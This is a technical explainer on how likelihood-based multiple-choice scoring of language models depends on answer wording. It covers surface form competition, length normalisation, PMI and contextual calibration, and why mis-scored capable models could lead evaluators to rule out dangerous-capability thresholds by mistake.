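# How answer wording affects likelihood-based capability scores, and what this means for safety thresholds

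## How a model's probabilities become a benchmark score

A benchmark for a language model is a set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage that the model answers correctly. In many common benchmarks, the evaluator supplies the possible answers instead of having the model write one, finds the probability that the model assigns to each as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. Scores of this kind are called likelihood-based. Each probability is for an exact string of text, and almost any answer can be worded in several ways, so the score depends partly on whether the benchmark's author chose a wording to which the model gives a high probability.

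An error of a few points from this source is mostly a nuisance when the aim is to compare models. It matters more in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Some of these evaluations are multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, which evaluators can score in the same ways as a school science quiz.

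A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety framework (its policy on severe risks) calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Ruling a threshold out means concluding from test results that a model is below it, and ruling it in means concluding that the model has reached it. If answer wording makes a score too low, it is easier to rule a threshold out by mistake.

### From tokens to a log-likelihood

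A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the text before it. For a two-token answer, this is the probability of the first token given the question, multiplied by the probability of the second token given the question and the first token.

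Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" and the options are "carbon dioxide", which is two tokens, and "oxygen", which is one. The probabilities below are invented.

| Option | Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | "carbon" | 0.30 | −1.204 |
| | "dioxide", after "carbon" | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| | whole option | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 | −1.255 |
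| oxygen | "oxygen" | 0.20 | −1.609 |

The evaluator compares −1.255 with −1.609, takes the higher number, and records "carbon dioxide" as the model's answer, which earns the mark. A probability of 0.99 for that answer would have earned the same mark, since only the order of the options counts. The two options together have a probability of 0.485, and the other 0.515 is spread over continuations that the benchmark does not score. Some of that may well be on "CO2", which is the same right answer in another wording. This splitting of probability between wordings is known as surface form competition.

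The last column holds log-likelihoods. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the evaluator can add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. The ranking of the options stays the same because a larger probability always has a larger logarithm. Evaluators use logarithms because products of many small probabilities become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, as the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains. For example, 400 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a standard 64-bit number cannot hold and a computer would round to zero. The natural logarithm of that product is about −921, which a computer can store easily.

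Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write the general rule out in full. They maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness, open-source software that many of the studies in this field run on. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

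The software joins the question and the answer into one sequence and runs it through the model once. At every position, the model outputs probabilities for the next token. The software looks up the probability of each token in the answer, ignores the question's tokens, and adds the logarithms. One pass is enough because the answer is already in the sequence, so the model does not have to generate it.

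### Three ways to score one question

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, illustrates the choice of format with an example from ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The question is which material makes up most of Earth's core, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In answer-string scoring (also called cloze scoring), the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:", but not the options. The evaluator appends "basalt" and computes the log-likelihood of that string, then does the same with "iron", "magma" and "quartz". The model is correct if "iron" has the highest score. Often the evaluator first adjusts the scores for the length of each option, since each extra token can only lower the log-likelihood. This format came into use with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. No adjustment makes the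 format work for an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense when the prompt does not list the other options.

Option-letter scoring presents each question as a multiple-choice exam would. The prompt lists "A. basalt", "B. iron" and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, and marks the model correct if the right answer, here B, has the highest. The wording of the options still matters because it is part of the prompt, but the evaluator does not score its probability. MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects, originally used this format. Biderman and colleagues also describe a hybrid that lists the options in the prompt and then scores their full texts instead of the letters. Earlier versions of their software ran MMLU that way, so two published "MMLU scores" for one model may come from different procedures.

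In free generation, the model writes its own answer. The prompt contains the question, sometimes the answer options, and often a few solved examples to show what form the answer should take. The evaluator decides how to pick each token (always the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by probability) and when to stop. An exact-match grading rule would accept "Iron" but reject "Mostly iron, with some nickel", which is also right. Evaluators therefore write rules to extract the answer from the surrounding text, or have a person or another model grade the reply.

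Biderman and colleagues trace all of this to a single difficulty, which they call the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. A multiple-choice format avoids this difficulty by restricting the answers to a short list, so they can be marked mechanically. With answer-string scoring, however, the model still assigns probability to other wordings of each answer. The benchmark's author chooses one wording in advance, and the score leaves out the probabilities of the rest.

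### Why evaluators score likelihoods

The most obvious reason to score likelihoods is that it takes less computation. A written answer needs one pass through the model for each token, and the passes must run in sequence, while a four-option question needs at most four passes, however long the options are. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) measured the difference in *From Understanding to Generation*. They added wrong answers to four benchmarks that call for written answers (school mathematics, programming, trivia and reading comprehension) to make multiple-choice versions, then ran both versions on eight open models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the multiple-choice versions, they scored the full text of each option.

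Evaluation became more than 35 times faster on average, but the speedup varied widely between tests. Averaged over three model sizes, the time needed for the programming test fell from 115 minutes to under one, while the time for the mathematics test fell only from about 15 minutes to 7.

A fast multiple-choice score is of little use unless it tracks the slower score from written answers. Over a model's training, the correlation between the two averaged between 0.71 and 0.87, depending on the benchmark. Hangya and colleagues also tried a method that needs even less computation, which records only the log-likelihood of the correct answer, without comparing it with wrong options. This method tracked the written scores far less well on most of the benchmarks. On the trivia questions the correlation was −0.58, meaning that the likelihood of the right answers tended to fall as the written answers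 improved. The researchers recommend using the multiple-choice versions to follow a model between occasional written tests, not to replace those tests. They left out safety-related tests because they considered models of this size too weak for such tests to mean much.

The other big reason is that some models don't reliably answer questions. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with another question. An instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use in chat products, has had further training to follow requests. Developers still need to evaluate base models, as well as checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), because they want to know early whether a run is going well.

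Written answers can be nearly useless at that stage. *How2Everything* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of written how-to procedures, reports scores for successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.06 early in pretraining and 1.59 at the end, after nearly two million steps. A finished 32-billion-parameter model from the next generation scored 43. It would be hard to base a decision on the small model's gain. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 0.09 to 10.43, so the problem is worst for small models.

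Scores based on answer letters can also understate what a model knows. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model, on ARC-Easy in both multiple-choice formats. It scored 72.4% when they compared answer strings but 26.5%, about chance, when they compared letters, because it had not learned the lettered format. Gu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model stayed at chance on lettered MMLU questions until roughly 400 billion tokens into its training, while its answer-string score was already informative. Late in training, the letter score was more informative. Under their standard, evaluators therefore run both formats and keep the higher score. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a new 1-billion-parameter base model, follows that rule for most of its main tests but uses only letters for MMLU to save computation.

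Even multiple-choice accuracy may be at chance for the smallest trial models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute's next family of models, therefore uses the negative log-likelihood of a reference answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes, instead of accuracy. This number can improve long before any answer changes from wrong to right. Hangya and colleagues used much the same quantity, so their trivia result is a reason for some caution here.

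All three scoring methods require token probabilities, and many commercial interfaces don't provide them or provide only a few. People who run an open model on their own machines can use any of the three, but outsiders who test a closed model often have only its written replies.

### The case made for CompMath-MCQ

Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) explicitly defend likelihood scoring in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*. Their benchmark has 1,500 graduate-level questions in computational mathematics, newly written by university teachers, with three options each. For open models, they compute the log-likelihood of each option, divide it by the option's number of tokens, and take the option with the highest result as the model's answer.

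One advantage they name for likelihood scoring is that nobody has to parse a reply. When replies are parsed, a model may write "The correct answer is (c)" and lose the mark because the marking rule expected a bare letter. They seem plainly right about this advantage. For closed models, they used parsing instead, requiring a fixed output format and marking any reply that broke it as wrong, whatever answer it contained.

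They also argue that likelihoods are deterministic, whereas generated text varies with the settings for choosing tokens. This is only partly true. Gu and colleagues note that the batch size and the type of graphics processor can alter the arithmetic enough to flip an answer when two options are almost tied. Always taking the most probable token also removes most of the randomness from written answers, and Raimondi and colleagues did this with the closed models.

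The paper's table of results mixes two methods because token probabilities were not available for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9% based on its written choices, while Qwen3-Coder 30B, the best open model tested, scored 89.4% based on likelihoods. The difference in method could have widened or narrowed this 1.5-point gap.

Raimondi and colleagues also argue that the order and phrasing of the options can sway a model's written choice, and that likelihood ranking reduces this effect by comparing the model's preference over all the candidates. This is plausible for order whenever the prompt does not list the options, since each option is then scored separately. The claim about phrasing has yet to be tested. They did not reword their options and score them again, and the formula gives no reason to expect protection, because it sums over the tokens of one particular wording. Janeiro,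 Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, agree that likelihood scoring is deterministic and takes little compute, but found on other benchmarks that the scores shift when the answers are reworded.

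## How paraphrases divide the probability of one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual explanation for such shifts. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so different wordings of the same answer must share probability. A wrong option can therefore score higher than the listed wording of the right answer, even when the right answer has more probability across all its wordings. Holtzman and colleagues hypothesize that standard scoring underestimates models for this reason.

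"Surface Form Competition" takes its main example from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The question is what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A person would pick the whirlpool bath. With answer-string scoring, however, the prompt does not contain the list, and "bathtub" is a much more likely continuation than "whirlpool bath". Even if the model favors a bath, it may therefore give "puddle" a higher probability than "whirlpool bath", the only string scored as correct.

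In another of their examples, the question is which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, even though its knowledge of populations hasn't changed.

Differences in probability between wordings can be large. For the prompt "The bar closed because", Holtzman and colleagues report a log-likelihood of about −16 for "it was 3 AM" and about −20 for "it was 3:30AM". These are natural logarithms, so the first answer is about 55 times as probable as the second, though both explanations are equally sensible. Such differences matter little when a model writes its own answer, as long as most of the probability is on acceptable strings and the grader recognises them.

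Holtzman and colleagues also proposed a correction, PMI scoring, and tested the hypothesis on a dataset whose questions they could reverse so that the model scored the same string for every option. But they didn't directly measure how much competition there was between paraphrases, or whether it had changed a given answer.

### Comparing whole classes of wordings

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, supplied the missing definitions. For each option $\ell$, they define an equivalence class $G_\ell$, which contains every wording that expresses the same answer, including $\ell$ itself. The probability of the class is the sum of the probabilities of its members. The amount of surface form competition on a question $x$ is the probability that belongs to the options' classes but not to the listed wordings:

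$$\mathrm{SFC}(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

Answer-string scoring picks the option with the highest $P(\ell \mid x)$. A method unaffected by competition would pick the option with the highest $P(G_\ell \mid x)$, which also counts the probability the model gives to "bathtub" when the option says "whirlpool bath". If the two methods pick different options, competition has changed the prediction.

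*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a minimal example. The question is "Who barks?", the options are "dog" and "cat", and the model's whole vocabulary is three words: "dog" with a probability of 0.3, "puppy" with 0.3 and "cat" with 0.4. Answer-string scoring picks "cat". If "puppy" counts as another wording of "dog", the correct answer has a total probability of 0.6 and is chosen instead.

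Researchers usually can't compute the whole-class prediction because they don't have the full list of wordings. What belongs on the list is also a matter of judgement. "Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" are the same answer to a question about getting under water, but not to a question about which fixture has jets. "Swimming pool" is a good answer to the original question, but it isn't a wording of any of the four options, so its probability belongs to no class. Replies like "I don't know", which Holtzman and colleagues say often get a high probability, also belong to no class.

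The exceptions are tasks with a few fixed labels. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system for spotting false statements about images, adds up the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and the versions with a leading space, and does the same for "False". For open-ended answers, the main approach is sampling. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar have the model generate many answers, group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities in each group. They use the totals to measure the model's uncertainty, not to mark its answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues took the idea of an equivalence class from them.

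Adding up the probabilities of the distinct strings sampled so far normally underestimates the probability of a meaning, since there are usually other strings with that meaning that haven't been sampled. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) therefore treats the sum as a lower bound. The shortfall is likely to be largest for answers that can be worded in many ways, which is where an evaluator would most want the total.

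### Why only unequal shares change the answer

It may seem that any division of probability must hurt, but that's not so. Write the probability of a listed wording as the probability of its class, multiplied by the fraction of the class that this wording holds. Taking logarithms gives:

$$\log P(\ell \mid x) = \log P(G_\ell \mid x) + \log \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{P(G_\ell \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right measures how strongly the model favours the answer in any wording. The second is the logarithm of the listed wording's share of its class. A share is at most 1, so this term is zero or negative.

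For two options $a$ and $b$ with shares $s_a$ and $s_b$, subtracting one equation from the other gives:

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(G_a \mid x)}{P(G_b \mid x)} + \log \frac{s_a}{s_b}$$

If the shares are equal, whether both are 90% or both are 1%, the last term is zero and the listed wordings have the same ratio as the classes. In the barking example, the share of "dog" was one half and the share of "cat" was 1. If "kitten" is added to the vocabulary and the 0.4 is split evenly between "cat" and "kitten", "dog" scores higher than "cat", 0.3 to 0.2, even though more wordings now divide the probability. An answer changes from right to wrong only when the shares favour the wrong option by a larger factor than the classes favour the right one.

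The next example uses invented numbers for a question with one right and one wrong option.

| Option | Probability of the class | Probability of the listed wording | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.62 | 0.02 | 3.2% |
| Wrong | 0.06 | 0.05 | 83% |

Counting all its wordings, the right answer is about 10 times as probable as the wrong one. However, the wording listed as the wrong option has a share of its answer's probability about 26 times as large as the share held by the wording listed as the right option. The wrong option is therefore about 2.5 times as probable as the right one (0.05 against 0.02), and the model is marked wrong even though it gives the right answer a probability of 0.62.

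The listed wording would still lose if the other correct wordings were removed. Suppose an evaluator banned those wordings, which have a combined probability of 0.60, and scaled up every remaining string in proportion so that the total was again 1. The listed correct wording would rise from 0.02 to 0.05 and the wrong option from 0.05 to 0.125, so the wrong option would still be 2.5 times as likely. To correct the result, the evaluator has to count the 0.60 toward the right answer or list a better wording.

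When paraphrases take the same share of probability from every option, the ranking of the options doesn't change, but their probabilities still fall. This matters because developers often track a small model's progress by the probability of the right answer, since accuracy may stay at chance for a long time. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring small models early in training and found that answer-string scoring was the better format for them. It distinguishes two continuous scores: the right option's own probability, and that probability as a fraction of the total for all the listed options. If each listed wording's share of its answer's probability fell from one half to one quarter, accuracy and the second score would stay the same, but the first score would halve. Qian and colleagues preferred the first score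 for small models. When a developer uses it to compare training datasets, one dataset may therefore score higher simply because it contains more of the benchmark's phrasing.

### When competition cannot have changed the answer

Since the classes are usually unknown, Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a quantity that an evaluator can compute from the listed options alone. They chose the probability mass on answer choices (PMA), the total probability of all the listed wordings:

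$$\mathrm{PMA}(x) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x)$$

The probability that the model gives to other wordings of the options is part of the remaining $1 - \mathrm{PMA}$, so competition from them can't exceed that amount. It can be much smaller, because the remainder also covers "swimming pool", "I don't know" and everything else the model might write.

The options' probabilities are guaranteed to total no more than 1 only if no option is the beginning of another. The probability of the string "United States" already includes every continuation that starts with those words, such as "United States of America", so adding the two would count the longer one twice. An evaluator who adds up the probabilities of the wordings in a class has to avoid the same mistake. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that options rarely overlap in this way. At most 24 of their 1,140 MMLU questions had such a pair, along with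 5 of 500 in CommonsenseQA and none of 500 in OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

PMA makes it possible to prove that some predictions are safe. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the top-ranked option and $p_2$ that of the runner-up. The top option's class has a probability of at least $p_1$, because it contains the listed wording. The runner-up's class has at most $p_2 + (1 - \mathrm{PMA})$, which it reaches only if every bit of probability outside the options is on other wordings of the runner-up. Options ranked lower have an even lower maximum. So the top option must also have the most probable class if:

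$$1 - \mathrm{PMA} < p_1 - p_2$$

Competition between paraphrases can't change the prediction when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that were on synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be the prediction.

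The bound gives no assurance for the invented photosynthesis question from the explanation of log-likelihoods. There, "carbon dioxide" had a probability of 0.285 and "oxygen" had 0.20, a gap of 0.085, while the probability outside the options was 0.515. If other wordings of "oxygen" had more than 0.085 of this outside probability and irrelevant strings had the rest, the whole-class prediction would be "oxygen".

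But the remainder is unlikely to be distributed that way. Much of it could be on "CO2", which would put the class of the right answer even further ahead than the listed wording. Meeting the bound guarantees that no competing answer is more probable than the predicted one, but this may also be true when the bound isn't met.

The condition almost always fails with answer-string scoring. The gap in probability between two options cannot exceed PMA, the total for all of them, so the condition can hold only if PMA is above one half. When the prompt contains only a question, models usually assign far less than that to the listed strings. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, with up to eight solved examples before each question. When the prompt did not show the options, the condition held for fewer than 8% of the questions in every test of five of the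 models. For the sixth, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, it held for at most 19.6%. Listing the options in the prompt raises PMA greatly, at least when the prompt also includes a solved example.

These figures don't show that competition spoiled the other 80% or 90% of the answers, because the ranking of the options can carry a lot of information even when all of them are improbable. With no solved examples, text-davinci-003 gave the CommonsenseQA options a total probability that rounds to zero, but it still ranked the right one first on 62.8% of the questions, where guessing would get 20%.

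PMA also doesn't show which option the shares favor. In the table above, PMA is 0.07 and the amount of competition is 0.61. If the classes stay at 0.62 and 0.06, but the right answer's listed wording has a probability of 0.06 and the wrong one's has 0.01, neither measure changes. The right option, however, now wins by 6 to 1.

### Many wordings or one unfamiliar wording

The wording a benchmark lists can have a small share of an answer's total probability for two reasons, which discussions of surface form competition tend not to distinguish. The probability may be spread thinly over many wordings, or it may be concentrated on a wording other than the listed one.

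Suppose all the wordings of a right answer have a combined probability of 0.60 (the class probability), and the listed wording has 0.05, or one twelfth of it. A wrong option with a probability of 0.08 would then score higher than the right answer. The solution depends on how the other 0.55 is divided. If the listed wording is "whirlpool bath" and "bathtub" has the whole 0.55, the evaluator can list "bathtub" instead. If eleven other wordings have 0.05 each, no choice of wording helps, and the evaluator would have to add the twelve probabilities together.

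The share can be split to keep these apart. If $b$ is the most probable wording in the class, then:

$$\log \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{P(G_\ell \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(b \mid x)}{P(G_\ell \mid x)} + \log \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right is the loss from dividing the answer's probability among paraphrases, which occurs even with the best wording. The second is the loss from listing a wording other than the best one.

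Holtzman and colleagues attribute the low probability of "whirlpool bath" to its rarity, so it is a better example of that effect than of probability being divided among paraphrases. But they also write that scoring methods that ignore competition will favour answers with fewer paraphrases, which follows only if division is what matters. An answer with a hundred paraphrases is at little disadvantage if the benchmark lists the one that holds 90% of the probability, while an answer with two can be at a great disadvantage if the benchmark lists the less probable one.

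Janeiro and colleagues report log-likelihoods that allow a rough estimate of both effects on a real question. They tested a 1-billion-parameter English model, which they had trained themselves, on an ARC-Easy question about ecological relationships. The right option, "parasite-host", had a log-likelihood of −4.2 (a probability of about 0.015), which was lower than the −3.6 (0.027) for "mutualism". The single word "parasitism" had −0.5 (0.61), making it about 40 times more probable than the listed wording.

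Nearly all of the drop in probability came from listing an unfamiliar wording, and division had a far smaller effect. The three wrong options had a combined probability of about 0.05, which leaves at most 0.95 for the right answer's class. "Parasitism" therefore held at least 64% of the class's probability, so division lowered its probability by a factor of at most about 1.6.

That is one question, which Janeiro and colleagues picked to illustrate their point. Their appendix has broader evidence. They scored each option under up to six wordings, once by keeping only the most probable wording and once by adding up the probabilities of all of them. On ARC and HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages), the two methods gave accuracies within 0.7 points of each other at every model size. Adding should have made a noticeable difference if division among many wordings were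 the main problem, so this suggests that unfamiliar wording causes most of the distortion in scores on these tests. The evidence isn't conclusive, because six wordings are a small sample and neither method would capture probability spread over many rarer ones.

How rare a wording is depends on a model's training data, which matters when comparing models. A model trained on more informal text may assign "U.S. of A." a higher probability than another model does, and it would then score higher on that wording even if both had the same knowledge of geography.

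### How wording can raise a score

The arithmetic does not depend on which option is correct. If we swap the labels in the earlier table, the option with a class probability of 0.62 is wrong and the one with 0.06 is right. Answer-string scoring still picks the second option, whose listed wording has a probability of 0.05, so the model is marked correct even though it assigns far more probability to the wrong answer.

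Janeiro and colleagues found real cases of this too. In one, the options included "They slow down", which is correct, and "They speed up". The same 1-billion-parameter model gave them log-likelihoods of −9.9 and −12.5, making the correct answer about 13 times as likely. With the parallel wordings "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the log-likelihoods were −8.2 and −8.1. The two answers were now nearly equally likely, so the earlier lead had come from the choice of words.

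In another question, the right answer, "the direction of the motion", had a log-likelihood of −7.2, and the wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" had −20.8. Shortening the wrong option to "distance traveled" raised its log-likelihood to −4.4, above the right answer's, so the model got the question wrong. The original question was easy for the model partly because its author had worded a wrong option clumsily. However, "distance traveled" is such a common phrase that it might be probable after almost any physics question, which is the problem PMI scoring is meant to address.

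There is still a reason to expect the error to lower the scores of capable models more often than it raises them. Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions, and uneven shares reverse one in ten of the model's answers at random. A model whose class probabilities favour the right answer on 90 questions would lose 9 marks and gain 1, for a score of 82. A model that favours the right answer on only 50 would lose 5 and gain 5, so its score would stay at 50. Random differences in wording push scores towards chance, which lowers the highest scores the most. Evaluators could therefore wrongly rule out a dangerous capability because a capable model scored too low.

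The effects of wording in real benchmarks may not be random in this way, because benchmark writers may word right and wrong options differently. When Janeiro and colleagues gave every ARC-Easy option its most probable wording, their small English model went from right to wrong on 149 questions and from wrong to right on 102. If the second set of scores is more accurate, the original wording had slightly inflated that model's score. An evaluator who has only the original wordings can't tell from the score whether it is too high or too low.

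## Correcting a score for length and for common wording

The oldest corrections for wording use only the one string that the benchmark lists for each option. The evaluator rescales that string's log-likelihood, either by the string's length or by the likelihood the model assigns to it without the question.

### Dividing by length

Plain answer-string scoring tends to favour short options, and the usual remedy is to take an average. For a listed wording $\ell$ with $T_\ell$ tokens and $C_\ell$ characters, the two common versions are:

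$$\text{per token: } \frac{\log P(\ell \mid x)}{T_\ell} \qquad\qquad \text{per character: } \frac{\log P(\ell \mid x)}{C_\ell}$$

OpenAI divided each answer's log-likelihood by its token count in most of its GPT-3 tests, according to *Multiple choice normalization*, a post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the Evaluation Harness. The harness itself divides by bytes, which are the same as characters in plain English text. It reports accuracy with this division as "acc_norm" and without it as "acc". EleutherAI avoids dividing by tokens because models split text differently. Two models could give every string the same probability and still get different scores because one splits "whirlpool" into more tokens.

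### Comparing with a prompt that has no question

Some strings are likely to follow almost any question. To correct for this, the evaluator can measure how likely each option is without the question and discount its score accordingly.

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this for tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The evaluator gives the model a prompt with a meaningless placeholder where the real content would go. Any preference among the labels is then a bias, and the evaluator chooses a weight $w_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ that make all the labels score the same on the placeholder. The same numbers then apply to real questions:

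$$w_\ell \, P(\ell \mid x) + b_\ell$$

The simplest solution is to set every offset to zero and make each weight 1 divided by the label's probability after the placeholder.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed PMI scoring (short for pointwise mutual information) for options that change from question to question. It subtracts the option's log-likelihood after a short neutral string $d$, which they call a domain premise:

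$$\mathrm{PMI}(\ell) = \log P(\ell \mid x) - \log P(\ell \mid d)$$

The domain premise is "? the answer is:" for CommonsenseQA and "because" for questions about causes. Holtzman and colleagues first tried using no premise, but the estimates varied wildly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to assign probabilities to fragments of text without preceding context. OpenAI had used a similar score for GPT-3 on three tests (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a set of English reading exams). EleutherAI notes that OpenAI gave no reason for choosing those three, except that it improved the results.

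### One question under five rules

The table below returns to the man who wants to submerge himself in water. All the log-likelihoods are invented, as are the token counts.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | After the question | After a placeholder | After "? the answer is:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| puddle | 1 | 6 | −5.0 | −10.5 | −9.5 |
| cup | 1 | 3 | −6.0 | −8.0 | −7.5 |
| coffee cup | 2 | 10 | −8.0 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
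| whirlpool bath | 2 | 14 | −9.8 | −14.8 | −15.8 |

The five rules give these scores. For contextual calibration, the table uses the simplest solution and shows the logarithm of the result.

| Rule | puddle | cup | coffee cup | whirlpool bath | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −5.0 | −6.0 | −8.0 | −9.8 | puddle |
| Per token | −5.0 | −6.0 | −4.0 | −4.9 | coffee cup |
| Per character | −0.83 | −2.00 | −0.80 | −0.70 | whirlpool bath |
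| Contextual calibration | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | puddle |
| PMI | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | whirlpool bath |

Dividing by tokens helps "coffee cup" because "cup" is easy to predict after "coffee", so the second token raises the average. Dividing by characters picks the right answer only because that answer happens to be a long string. Contextual calibration and PMI are the same operation here, and they disagree only because their neutral prompts give the options slightly different probabilities. PMI scores therefore still depend on how the evaluator words the domain premise.

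### The results for GPT-2 and GPT-3

The main evidence for PMI scoring dates from 2021 and concerns models far weaker than today's. Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3 on 16 splits of 13 datasets, without solved examples in the prompt. Depending on the model, PMI was the best rule or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the splits. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters:

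| Test | Plain | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Only the scoring rule differs between the columns. Changing it moved one model's score by almost 25 points on OpenBookQA and almost 24 on HellaSwag, and no rule was best on all five tests. If a developer had set a cutoff of 50% on OpenBookQA, this model would have been well below it under plain scoring and well above it under PMI.

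PMI's disadvantage on ARC-Easy also grew with model size. PMI scored 5.7 points below plain scoring for the smallest GPT-3 model tested and 10.2 points below for the largest. On OpenBookQA, its advantage stayed between 22 and 26 points at all four sizes.

Holtzman and colleagues could compare PMI with contextual calibration on only five tests, using scores that Zhao and colleagues had published. PMI scored higher on all five with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and on four with the largest GPT-3. The exception was SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where calibration scored 75.8 and PMI 71.4. Neither score is strong evidence on its own, because the largest model's PMI score had a standard deviation of 14 points across the 15 SST-2 prompts that Holtzman and colleagues tried.

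### Reversing the question

Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that PMI works by removing surface form competition, so Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation using COPA, a set of two-option questions about causes and effects. In the original form, the prompt is "The bar closed because" and the evaluator scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In their version, COPA Flipped, the prompt is either "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the evaluator scores "the bar closed" after each. The scored text is now the same for both options, so neither can score higher because its wording is more common.

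The reversal works as intended for this question. In the original form, the log-likelihoods of "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" differed by about 4. In the reversed form, the scored text is "the bar closed", and its log-likelihood is about −12 with either time.

If competition had been lowering the plain scores in general, reversal should raise them. The caption of the results table says that it does, but the figures in the table are mixed:

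| Parameters | Plain, original | PMI, original | Any rule, flipped | Change in plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.2 | +2.2 |
| 350M | 67.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 | −0.6 |
| 760M | 69.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 | +1.0 |
| 1.6B | 69.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | +4.0 |
| 2.7B | 68.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| 6.7B | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 | +1.0 |
| 13B | 79.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 | −0.2 |
| 175B | 85.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 | −1.6 |

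With plain scoring, four models improved, one stayed the same and three got worse, including the largest. On average, scores rose by 0.7 points. Every score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions. If so, the largest model answered about 8 fewer questions correctly, and most of the other changes were smaller.

Holtzman and colleagues also point out that all the rules agree on the flipped questions. They must agree, because both options have the same continuation, so dividing by its length or subtracting its log-likelihood without the premise changes both scores in the same way. The rules would agree even for a model unaffected by competition.

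In theory, PMI on the original questions should choose the same answers as plain scoring on the flipped ones, because $P(\ell \mid x)/P(\ell)$ equals $P(x \mid \ell)/P(x)$ by Bayes' rule and $P(x)$ is the same for every option. But for the largest model, PMI on the original questions scored 5.6 points higher. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because the original questions are more naturally phrased, and because "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites. Their explanation is plausible, but awkward phrasing in the flipped questions could just as well have hidden a real gain from removing competition.

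So COPA Flipped shows that wording effects disappear when the scored string is fixed, but not that they were the main reason for plain scoring's lower accuracy. Even a clear gain wouldn't have shown whether the problem was paraphrases dividing an answer's probability or the length and rarity of the listed strings, because reversal removes all of these differences at once.

### Why PMI can penalise a right answer

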